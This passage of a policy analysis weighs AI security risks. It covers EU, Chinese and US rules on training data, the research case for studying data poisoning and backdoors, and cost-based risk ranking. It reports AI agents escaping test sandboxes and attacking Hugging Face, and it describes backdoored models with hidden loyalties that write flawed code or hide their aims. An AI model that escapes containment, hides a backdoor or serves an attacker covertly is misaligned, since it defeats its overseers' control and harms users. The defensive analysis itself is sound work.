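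IBM also reported that 97% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper controls on access to AI. To tell whether such controls help prevent breaches, we would also need to know what share of organisations without an AI breach lacked them. If that share were also 97%, IBM's figure would show only that the controls were rare.

### From a count to a likelihood

A verified incident proves that something can happen outside a laboratory, and often shows how. Once duplicates and false reports are gone, the number of records is the minimum number of real events. To estimate likelihood, an analyst also needs to know how many systems were exposed and for how long. Suppose a database lists 50 incidents in a year involving agents that can send email, and 200 involving simple chatbots. If companies ran 10,000 of the agents and a million of the chatbots, the yearly rates would be 0.5% and 0.02%.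 Although the chatbots had four times as many incidents, each agent would be 25 times as likely to have one.

Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. The number of recorded agent incidents could double because attacks succeeded more often, because companies ran twice as many agents, or because a new database started collecting reports. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third as companies gave more models tools and permissions, so its rise could reflect wider use even if each agent posed the same risk as before.

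A count is even less useful for judging severity, because large and small incidents each add one record. The exposure of 50,000 children's conversations with Bondu's toys counts the same as the exposure of 300 million messages from Chat & Ask AI. Comparing categories by damage would require records of the number of people affected, the kind of harm and the cost of recovery.

Even complete records would cover only a few years, which is too short to show how often rare disasters happen. If a disastrous attack had a 5% chance each year, a three-year record would contain no example about 86% of the time (0.95³). This applies equally to a backdoor in a widely used model and a hijacked agent with access to a bank's payment system. Estimates of such losses therefore have to come from studying what an attacker could reach and what the damage would cost.

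## Which parts of the system do laws and official standards cover?

A company with little evidence about how often an attack happens will often start with what the law requires. People who want more work on training data complain that this misdirects spending, because the rules concentrate on finished products. The text of the rules is easy to check, but a law can name data poisoning without anyone verifying whether developers look for it, and it can regulate training data closely for reasons unrelated to attackers, such as copyright or bias.

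### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its most detailed technical requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess who can repay a loan. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to manage how they collect data and where it comes from (RGPD, *Article 10*). The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*).

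These requirements catch careless work better than sabotage. The poisoned examples in Draganov and colleagues' experiment looked like ordinary short answers, so a search for errors would have missed most of them. The duty to know where data came from is more useful against an attacker, because it helps a developer remove a poisoned source.

Article 15, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to take measures, "where appropriate", against attempts to manipulate a system's training data or pretrained components. It also covers inputs designed to make the model err and attacks on confidentiality. The article therefore applies to the training pipeline, data handling and deployment. It doesn't mention prompt injection, although the clause on misleading inputs fits it reasonably well.

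The duty falls on whoever puts the high-risk system on the market. If the bank built a loan-scoring tool on its licensed model, it would be responsible for poisoning in data it had never seen. To address this, the Act requires suppliers to agree in writing to give the bank the information and technical access it needs, but this helps only if the supplier knows its own data well.

These requirements do not apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they delayed the requirements because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up national authorities. A system already on the market before its date is generally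 exempt unless its design changes significantly. For example, a private lender could release a credit-scoring tool in November 2027 and never have to comply with Article 15 if it left the design alone.

Even after those dates, developers will assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses, and national authorities will be able to check that compliance later. Neither article will probably cover the bank's customer assistant, because answering questions and opening disputes are not on the high-risk list.

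### General-purpose models

Developers of large language models have had duties under Article 53, in a separate chapter of the Act, since August 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the main ones: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Free open-source models are exempt from the first two, unless they are powerful enough to fall under Article 55.

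The documentation must describe where the data came from and how the developer filtered it, including any measures to detect unsuitable sources. A regulator can ask to see the documentation, and the bank is entitled to a shorter version that also covers the data's origin. Most deployers could not learn this much before the Act.

The public summary follows a Commission template and lists the main data collections used to train a model, according to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*. For text scraped from the web, large developers must also name the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. A deployer can use this list to check whether a site later found to be poisoned was a major source for its model, but an attacker can also use it to choose which sites to poison.

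Article 55 adds duties for developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, these developers must report serious incidents and "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. They must also test the model by attacking it, and under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, they should do so particularly before its first release.

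The article doesn't specify what adequate protection includes. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* extends this protection to the model's whole lifecycle where appropriate, and lists weights, servers and datasets among the things a developer might secure. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is much more specific. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and criminal groups, an approach similar to RAND's security levels. Most of the measures that follow protect the weights. For example, developers keep a register of every device that stores a copy, restrict access to the weights, run background checks on staff and isolate models that might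 try to copy themselves.

One item on the Code's list addresses sabotage of training by having developers check training data for signs of tampering. The Code doesn't define these signs or specify how much of the data to check, so a developer could satisfy the wording with a weak filter. A developer may also replace the check with another measure that it considers equally effective.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires developers to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. These roles cover systemic risk as a whole, so a developer can fill them all without putting anyone in charge of the integrity of its training data.

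Other EU rules cover training data for different purposes. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that generate material showing child abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless adequate safeguards prevent it. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) notes that the recitals list cleaning the training data among those safeguards. A developer who follows this advice removes illegal images but has no reason to look for a harmless-looking sentence that plants a backdoor.

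### What the Commission has enforced

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the requests on 26 August.

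The Commission sent one set of questions to some developers of the most advanced models. According to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, the main concern was how these developers stop people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how developers monitor a model after release. It sent more than 30 companies separate questions about copyright and missing summaries of training data. Euractiv had reported earlier that many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none.

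The first enforcement of training-data rules was about whether developers had disclosed the data and used it lawfully. The security questions Virkkunen described covered theft, evaluation and use, but not poisoning.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, traces the doubt to the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

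A Commission official disagrees with some of the lawyers. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the official accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but argues that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Article 55 gives this view some support, since it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its use. But the duty applies to developers of models already on the market, and one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased research model. If the official's reading prevails, the law will cover such a failure only after it has harmed somebody outside the company, and won't cover a developer whose sandbox is equally weak but happens to cause no such harm.

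On 6 November, Virkkunen asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She said both companies had filed reports, but that the Commission had still learned of some cases from the press. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their security practices.

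In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Fines for inadequate security can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

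If the answers to the Commission's written questions are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, researchers and campaign groups object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them. That objection is fair for the security duties, because only an inspection of the data, or of the records of the check, could confirm a company's claim that it checked its data for tampering.

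### Personal data and banking rules

Data protection law is older, and regulators have used it far more. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires organisations to protect personal data against unauthorised access, loss and alteration, and to test those protections regularly. After a breach, an organisation must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. These duties would apply if the bank's chat logs leaked, whether or not the model caused the leak.

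Data protection rules can also apply to data that a model has memorised. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, a developer must show that the chance of extracting personal data is insignificant, whether someone attacks the model or just asks it questions. Tests that measure how easily data can be extracted have therefore become legal evidence. If the data was used unlawfully, a regulator may order the developer to delete the dataset or, in serious cases, the model.

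In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users other people's chat titles and payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing the leak among other concerns. OpenAI blocked access from Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. No AI-specific security duty has yet affected a product so quickly.

The GDPR offers little protection against poisoning because it covers only personal data. Altering a customer's record is tampering with personal data, but a poisoned forum post that links an ordinary file path to a malicious command may contain none.

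A bank in the EU also has to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which wasn't written for AI and has applied since January 2025. The bank must keep a register of its technology suppliers and report major incidents. Supervisors can also select important institutions for tests, held at least once every three years, in which specialists imitate real attackers against live systems. If the assistant supports one of the bank's critical functions, such a test could include planting an instruction in a payment reference. This testing is stricter than any check the AI Act currently requires for the deployed assistant.

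### Sampling training data in China

China's rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023 and require training data to come from lawful sources. A technical document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee added numerical tests in 2024. A national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654, has applied since November 2025.

Under the 2024 document, a developer samples each source before collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. The developer then checks at least 4,000 random items from the whole training set by hand, and at least 96% must pass. These figures give an inspector something definite to verify. They also show how little a content check reveals about poisoning. Take the 250 poisoned documents among 155 million in the earlier pretraining example:

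expected number in a sample of 4,000: 4,000 × 250 ÷ 155,000,000 ≈ 0.006

A developer could meet the standard and still train a backdoored model, because the sample would include a poisoned document less than 1% of the time. Even if it did, the dataset could pass, since the test allows 160 bad items in 4,000. The inspector might also fail to recognise the document, because the list of prohibited content mostly covers matters such as subversion, discrimination and false information.

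Besides data, the standard covers testing the model's answers, separating training systems from live ones, and monitoring for malicious inputs. It is formally a recommendation, but officials draw on it when a company submits the security assessment required to launch a public service. Companies therefore have a strong reason to treat it as binding.

### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Huxiu points out that later rounds of training count towards the total. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. "Modification" covers an intruder who edits the weights, but not someone who poisons a web page months before a model is trained on it.

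The law lets developers choose their own protections. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, for example if a company doesn't follow its own framework or lies about it. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The main duties begin on 1 January 2027, so they had not yet been enforced in December 2026.

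Illinois's SB 315 lists both development and deployment among the activities it regulates, according to Huxiu. The commentary argues that the main disclosure duties in these state laws still start at deployment, and that the laws reach training indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits. Audits could improve on self-reporting, but an auditor who checks whether a company followed its published procedures will find a skipped procedure more easily than a poisoned document.

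### Guidance that names tampered data

Voluntary guidance treats poisoned data much more seriously than binding law does. The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, has 13 principles covering AI systems from design to disposal. It acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. It therefore calls for developers who use public data to record the address of each scraped page and when they collected it, so they can search for a poisoned source later. It also calls for developers to publish hashes of model components so customers can verify them.

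The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a full European standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. This standard is separate from the ones that CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act, so following it doesn't create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. The bank could still bind a supplier to the standard by contract.

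In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance on AI data security with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously altered data and data that gradually stops matching the real world. It warns about expired domains in datasets and recommends hashes, digital signatures and provenance records. It is much less useful for addressing prompt injection.

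The US standards agency, NIST, has published several documents with different uses. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy describes attacks on every part of the system but sets no requirements. NIST's secure development practices for generative AI, from July 2024, recommend that developers confirm the integrity of data before using it for training or fine-tuning, and look for signs of poisoning. Its Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to protecting AI systems, defending networks with AI and resisting attackers who use AI. Nobody checks whether a private company follows any of these documents unless a contract or another rule requires it.

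### Coverage compared

The table gives the position in December 2026. "Developer" here includes a company that builds its own high-risk system on someone else's model.

| Rule or guidance | Training pipeline | Data handling | Deployment | Binding or voluntary | Who must act | How compliance is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Data quality and origin; poisoning named | Confidentiality attacks named | Misleading inputs named | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Developers of high-risk systems | Mostly self-assessment, with possible inspection |
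| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation and public data summary | Little | Information for deployers | Binding; enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models | AI Office requests |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Protection of weights; Code adds a tampering check | Little on users' data | Adversarial tests, monitoring and incident reports | Article binding, Code voluntary | Developers of the most powerful models | Developers' reports and AI Office requests; evaluations possible |
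| GDPR | Lawful use of personal data | Security, deletion and breach reports | Personal data in the running system | Binding | Organisations that control or process personal data | Regulators' investigations, orders and fines |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Technology suppliers | Security of financial firms' data | Security and resilience of live systems | Binding | Banks and other financial firms | Supervision; attack tests for selected firms |
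| China's measures and GB/T 45654 | Lawful sources and content sampling | Personal data in training and use | Tests of answers and input monitoring | Measures binding, standard formally voluntary | Providers of public services | Security assessment and filing |
| California's SB 53 | Protection of unreleased weights | Little | Risk assessments and incident reports | Binding since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for large ones | Published frameworks; attorney general |
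| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Little | Similar, with faster incident reports | Binding from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | State oversight and penalties |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Development named | Little | Deployment named | Binding once in force | Frontier developers | Outside audits |
| UK code and EN 304 223 | Data origin, hashes and supply chain | Access and disposal | Monitoring, updates and testing | Voluntary | Developers, operators and data custodians | Contracts or voluntary assessment |
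| CISA and partners' guidance | Provenance and altered data | Encryption, access and deletion | Data used in operation | Voluntary | Organisations that build or run AI | None |
| NIST's documents | Attacks described; data integrity checks | Attacks and controls described | Attacks and controls described | Voluntary | Any organisation | None, unless a contract requires it |

Every text in the table covers some part of the training pipeline, so the rules as written do not concentrate on deployment. Article 15 of the AI Act names data poisoning but not prompt injection, which OWASP's practitioners ranked as the top risk. The Act also gives operators little guidance on exactly how to limit an agent's tools.

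The claim is stronger for duties that someone outside the company tests. None of these rules currently requires developers to search their training data for tampering and also has an outsider test how well they do it. The EU's explicit duty on data poisoning hasn't taken effect, and the Code's tampering check relies on what signatories report. China has a numerical test for training data, but it checks for prohibited content rather than tampering.

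Deployment gets only slightly more outside testing, mostly from banking supervisors. Enforcement is by far the strongest for data handling, because privacy regulators have years of practice and a leaked database is easy to recognise. Within the training pipeline, the rules cover stolen weights and unlawful data much more thoroughly than corrupted data.

Part of the reason is that an inspector can confirm that a company encrypts its weights or reported a breach within 72 hours, whereas no reliable test can certify that 155 million documents contain no poison. A law that required such a certificate would create paperwork without assuring anyone that the data was clean. Records of provenance are easier to check. Suppose a developer has lost the source or the hash of 5% of its documents. An auditor who picked 100 documents at random and asked for both would find at least one gap about 99% of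 the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The audit would show whether the developer could trace and remove a poisoned source once someone found one, but not whether the data was clean.

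## Is there too little research on training data and pipelines?

No reliable test for poisoned training data exists yet, so no law can require one. Some people conclude that researchers should do much more work on training data and pipelines, even if companies are right to spend most of their security budgets elsewhere.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) make the fullest argument for this in *AI Integrity*, a policy report for the US government. They define integrity as keeping an AI system free from secret or unauthorised changes, and argue that it gets less attention than confidentiality or availability. Companies already pay to keep their services running because an outage immediately costs them revenue. RAND has given developers a list of attacks and a scale of protection for stolen weights, but nothing comparable exists for corrupted models. One corrupted model can affect everyone who uses it,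 detection methods are immature, and companies have little commercial reason to improve them.

Banerjee and Aarne worry most about subversion, in which an attacker makes the model serve the attacker's interests. The simplest of the three kinds they describe is bias, such as a consistent preference for the Chinese Communist Party's positions. They consider it the least worrying because evaluators can find it by asking many political questions, though removing it is harder. Basic backdoors, which they say are already feasible, can stay hidden during tests because a model might, for example, write insecure code only when it recognises a government project.

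The most serious kind is a secret loyalty, in which the model works for the attacker in many situations without a trigger and hides what it is doing. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation for this, but may gain them soon. Lamerton and Roger's models are a limited version, because they served their chosen politician only with certain users and made no plans of their own.

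### What the US government could do

One of Banerjee and Aarne's four proposals is for the government to organise exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into developers' systems, while private specialists who start with inside access try to poison a model. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The proposal is based on a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team, using only publicly available tools, exposed weak defences across the US government.

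They also propose voluntary NIST standards that set three levels of protection against theft and tampering, matching RAND's SL3 to SL5. A new centre under the Department of Homeland Security would let developers, data centre operators and security agencies share information about attacks. Developers would need legal protection to take part, because competition law may not clearly allow them to exchange details of poisoning attempts.

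Under the last proposal, government research agencies would hire three programme managers. One would fund work on detecting subversion, another on securing the machines that train models, and the third on AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a deployed model on the assumption that it may be corrupted. The proposals would therefore also pay for better deployment defences.

### How neglected is the subject?

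A count of research papers by the stage of the system they study would be the most direct evidence of neglect, but a good one is hard to find. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, for which they used ChatGPT-4o to help extract 93 threats from two incident databases and the academic literature. They write in the abstract that the leading attack methods fall disproportionately on pretraining and on the model in use, but in the introduction they also name testing and data collection among the most targeted stages. Their list of threats also doesn't show how many people work on each one.

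Researchers do study poisoning. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the main topics of early AI security research, alongside inputs that fool image classifiers. Governments and large companies have also paid for work on it, including the TrojAI programme, the 250-document experiment and Microsoft's backdoor scanner.

Recent lists of priorities give poisoning less prominence. Gekker and colleagues asked experts to score 68 possible projects, and none of the 18 priority areas they published is named for poisoning or training data. Some of the areas would still help, such as audits of AI companies and hardware that protects data and code while a model is running. The list is also sensitive to small changes of opinion. Fourteen experts rated importance from 1 to 5, and the organisers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. An expert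 who changed a 4 to a 5 would therefore raise a project's average by at least

90 ÷ 14 ≈ 6.4 points

The top project scored 46.89 and the tenth scored 35.20, so two such changes could have lifted the tenth project to first place.

The second ranking, by cost-effectiveness, takes account of existing work:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

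Under this formula, a project that nine other groups are already attempting scores a tenth of what it would score if nobody were working on it. This sensibly rewards neglected subjects, but it measures effort rather than progress. A project on detecting poisoning could score badly because many groups had tried it, even if none had produced a working defence. RAND and the security company Irregular, which wrote the agenda together, disclose that Irregular sells some of the services it recommends.

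Public funders had not settled the question either. The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), the programme for a meeting that April, gives the meeting's goal as identifying key issues and informing a research agenda.

There is much better evidence for a shortage of realistic tests and working defences. None of the pretraining experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Researchers outside the big companies cannot plant data in a commercial pretraining run and follow it through the developer's filters and post-training, so they extrapolate from models they can afford to train.

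Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) show in *Chasing Shadows* how common such extrapolation is. They reviewed all 72 papers centred on language models from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of nine methodological flaws. Of the 72, 47.2% applied findings from particular models to others without enough testing, and 73.6% described the model too vaguely for anyone to identify the exact version. The version can change a result considerably. When Evertz and colleagues ran the same attacks on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4.63% succeeded against one and 16.11% against the other.

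About half of these papers used language models as tools, for example to find flaws in software, and the review doesn't compare work on training with work on deployment. It therefore can't show that poisoning research is less reliable than research on prompt injection. But extrapolation is a greater concern in poisoning research, because experiments have produced conflicting results on whether larger models are more vulnerable.

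The review also found that in 20 of the papers, researchers had trained or probably trained models on unchecked data from the internet, and that none of these papers discussed the risk of poisoning. This is some evidence about researchers' habits, but it doesn't show how many of them study the subject.

### Does the damage last longer and spread further?

A backdoor usually outlasts a planted document, which is a good reason to study how to remove backdoors. But persistence matters only after an attack has succeeded, and clean post-training nearly eliminated some backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that poisoning public web pages is a "spray and pray" operation, in which the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering, whether the developer selects it, or whether it has the intended effect.

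The comparison with deployment is also a little unfair because it weighs a lasting backdoor against a single planted email. The email is dangerous because models can't reliably separate instructions from other text, and that weakness has persisted through many generations of models. If persistence justifies funding research on backdoors, it also justifies funding research on this weakness.

The argument from reach is stronger, because a widely used model can do a lot of harm even if it misbehaves very rarely. Suppose a poisoned model gives one harmful answer in every million. A developer that collects 100,000 test answers has only about a 10% chance of seeing a harmful one:

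1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

If users then ask the model a billion questions, it will give about 1,000 harmful answers. An attacker can increase that number by choosing a more common trigger, but the developer's testers are then also more likely to use that trigger.

Banerjee and Aarne use an imaginary attack in 2028 to illustrate how widely the damage from poisoned training data could spread. Chinese intelligence officers poison public code so that a popular coding agent adds subtle flaws to American software, and nobody notices for nine months. By then banks and government agencies have installed so much of the agent's code that they have to rewrite years of work. The scenario doesn't show how likely such an attack is to succeed, since the attackers also have to learn how the developer filters its data, get the poisoned code into the training run and avoid detection for months.

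Deployment flaws can also reach many people, as EchoLeak showed. But a corrupted model could take much longer to repair, and until then every product built on it would be suspect. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers to limit this danger. That would work well against an insider at one company, but less well against a poisoned web page that several companies had copied.

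### Who would pay for the research?

The best argument for public funding is that no single company would receive most of the benefit. Suppose a reliable way to find backdoors would cost $20 million to develop and save each of ten developers $5 million. The work would be worth $50 million to them together, but none would have a financial reason to pay for it alone. It would also benefit customers who might otherwise use a corrupted model, and people who might otherwise be harmed by software that the model wrote.

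Banerjee and Aarne add that many protections slow research down. Recording every change to a dataset takes storage, and requiring two people to approve each change takes time. A company that takes these precautions may fall behind a rival that doesn't, and its customers can't easily see the benefit. Customers can compare published success rates for prompt injection, so developers have some commercial reason to lower them. An extra million dollars of public money may therefore achieve more in poisoning research, although basic work on prompt injection would benefit everyone too.

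Companies do have some incentive to prevent tampering, since a corrupted model would badly damage their reputation. More money also doesn't guarantee results. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate research areas from a list of 105. The specialists rated evaluation and monitoring highest, and considered eight other areas very important but unlikely to make much progress with $10 million over two years. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that many of the most important projects are among the hardest, and that no single organisation can take them all on. Hard problems are less attractive to a company that needs a product next year, but a public funder also has to consider whether more money would bring progress on them yet.

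### The case against shifting effort

Opponents can point to the small number of confirmed attacks. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, lists four prominent "real-world" cases in a memorandum on data poisoning. One is a research study of a model that sets warfarin doses. Another, on Wikipedia and the image dataset LAION, is apparently the 2023 demonstration by Carlini and colleagues. The third is the Pravda network, whose effect on training nobody has established. Of the four, only the case of Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, is a confirmed attack.

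Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks on integrity are already happening. They rely on the DeepSeek claim, but the article they cite for it was co-written by the person who says he carried out the attack. Because few attacks have been confirmed, the argument for more research depends mainly on laboratory results and on what attackers might want to do. The shortage of confirmed cases doesn't prove that attacks are rare.

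Attackers also have easier options. Banerjee and Aarne don't expect criminals who want money to tamper with models, because ransomware and stolen data pay better for less work. They consider foreign states the most likely attackers, which makes the threat more pressing for a defence ministry than for a chain of shops. Even a state with access to a developer's systems might not bother to poison the data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, says that swapping a deployed model for a corrupted copy could be much easier, and that leading companies probably can't reliably prevent this. If so, some of the money for pipeline research should go to ordinary access controls before it goes to better poison detectors.

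The note also argues that poisoning could become catastrophic only once AI is as good as human experts at AI research, since a corrupted model could then pass its hidden loyalty on to its successors. It still calls for research to start now, mainly because good defences take many attempts to develop. Early experiments could also show when the danger is approaching and which records developers need to start keeping.

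### Advice for a firm and advice for a funder

Forrester's *AI And ML Security* advises companies to first protect the prompts that employees and customers use, then find all the other AI in the business, and only then secure the models themselves. This is the professional opinion of a research and consulting company that sells advice to security managers, not a measurement of risk. Forrester argues that most attacks on models are academic "for now", and that an intruder who wants data can simply trick a developer into giving up a password.

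The article is undated, but it mentions DeepSeek's rise to the top of the app charts and a security mistake that the company Wiz had just found at DeepSeek. That places it around late January 2025, before the 250-document experiment and the attack on LiteLLM. Forrester also says that technology, finance, healthcare and government can't let model security wait as other sectors can, so the bank shouldn't use the article as a reason to put it off.

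The order still makes sense for a shop with a customer chatbot. The shop can remove an unnecessary permission this week, but it can't inspect the data behind a model it rents, and it would gain little from buying an immature scanner. A research funder can't change the shop's permissions, but it can pay for a detection method that the shop's supplier may use in five years, and it can count the benefit to every other customer too.

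Advice to companies on what to fix conflicts with advice to governments on what research to fund only when someone uses one in place of the other. A company should still fix an easy deployment flaw even if scientists consider poisoning an important problem. Companies' spending is also a poor guide to whether governments should fund research on poisoning, because companies tend to buy defences that already exist.

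### Experiments that would change the estimate

In the most informative experiment, a developer would plant a harmful behaviour in its raw training data, apply its usual filters and post-training, and test the finished agent, repeating this several times at each of several model sizes. The estimated risk would rise sharply if a few hundred poisoned documents still produced the behaviour in the largest models. It would fall if the attack's success rate dropped steadily with model size, or if the filters removed nearly all the poisoned documents even when attackers adapted to them.

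Banerjee and Aarne say they are unsure how to run such a test. Poisoning a real training run could waste millions of dollars, so they suggest using a separate copy of the pipeline. The copy would need to be large enough for the results to apply to the real pipeline, so the developers would have to cooperate.

A cheaper experiment would measure how much planted text reaches a training set. Researchers could put harmless, unique sentences on websites they control or have permission to edit, then ask developers how many survived collection and filtering. This would test Graf and colleagues' estimate. If the true rate for commercial developers were a hundredth of that estimate, an attacker would need to reach a hundred times as many pages.

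Forethought proposes a contest between attackers and defenders to find out whether defences work. The defenders choose their data filters and model tests, then leave them unchanged while the attackers try to get past them. If the attackers fail, the organisers give them more help, such as knowledge of the filters or access to the half-trained model. Once an attack succeeds, the defenders improve their methods and the contest starts again. The final test should use new attacks, since defenders may otherwise learn to recognise only those they have already seen. It should also include clean models, to measure false alarms.

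Another experiment would test whether a developer can remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. One team would secretly plant a backdoor in a model. A second team would plant ten more, train the model to ignore those ten triggers, and check with the first team whether the secret backdoor had disappeared too. If this worked against many kinds of backdoor, and later poisoning couldn't restore them, developers could treat every new model this way before release. The argument from persistence would then be much weaker, because developers could remove backdoors they hadn't found.

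## How can risks this different be ranked?

A security team needs a shared unit, usually money per year, to compare a rare corruption of a model with a common hijacking of an assistant. Expected loss is the yearly frequency of a harmful event multiplied by its average cost. If prompt injection seriously damages the bank once every two years, at $400,000 each time, the expected loss is $200,000 a year, though the loss in any single year will be higher or lower.

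All the dollar figures and probabilities for the bank and its developer are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. They show how the method works and how much each assumption matters.

| Risk to the bank | Events per year | Cost of one event | Expected loss per year | Share of loss removed by a control | Yearly cost of the control | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
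| Prompt injection | 0.5 | $0.4 million | $200,000 | 50% | $20,000 | 5 |
| Leaked customer data | 0.3 | $1 million | $300,000 | 60% | $60,000 | 3 |
| Poisoned base model | 0.001 | $20 million | $20,000 | 5% | $100,000 | 0.01 |

The last column comes from this formula:

priority = yearly frequency × loss × share of loss removed ÷ cost of the control

The next dollar should go to prompt injection, even though a poisoned model would be the most expensive single event and leaks have the largest expected loss. A dollar spent on prompt injection avoids five dollars of loss, compared with one cent for a dollar spent on the base model. The bank's control against poisoning achieves little because the bank can't see the training data or rebuild the model.

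### Why the largest risk need not come first

*Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) compared ways of ranking risks in simple simulations. Formulas based only on the size of a risk, such as probability times impact, sometimes achieved as little as 60% of the risk reduction possible on the same budget. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100%, except with the smallest budgets. The simulations favoured all the formulas, because the risks were independent and no control affected another.

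The bank's figures show why small budgets are an exception. With $60,000, a bank that followed the ranking would buy the injection control, avoid $100,000 of loss, and have $40,000 left, too little for the leak control. It would do better to spend the full $60,000 on the leak control, which would avoid $180,000 of loss. With $80,000, it could afford both.

Returns also fall as a team keeps spending on the same risk. Gordon and Loeb's widely used economic model of this (2002) shows that a firm should not necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable information, which may be too expensive to protect. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the model, sets the stopping point where another dollar of spending reduces expected loss by only one dollar.

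For the bank, suppose the yearly injection loss that remains after spending *z* dollars is

200,000 ÷ (1 + *z*/20,000)

The first $20,000 spent on injection avoids $100,000 of loss, a return of 5. The second $20,000 avoids about $33,000, a return of 1.7, so the bank should buy the leak control first. A third $20,000 would avoid only about $17,000, less than it costs. The best total to spend on injection is about $43,000, or 22% of the original expected loss.

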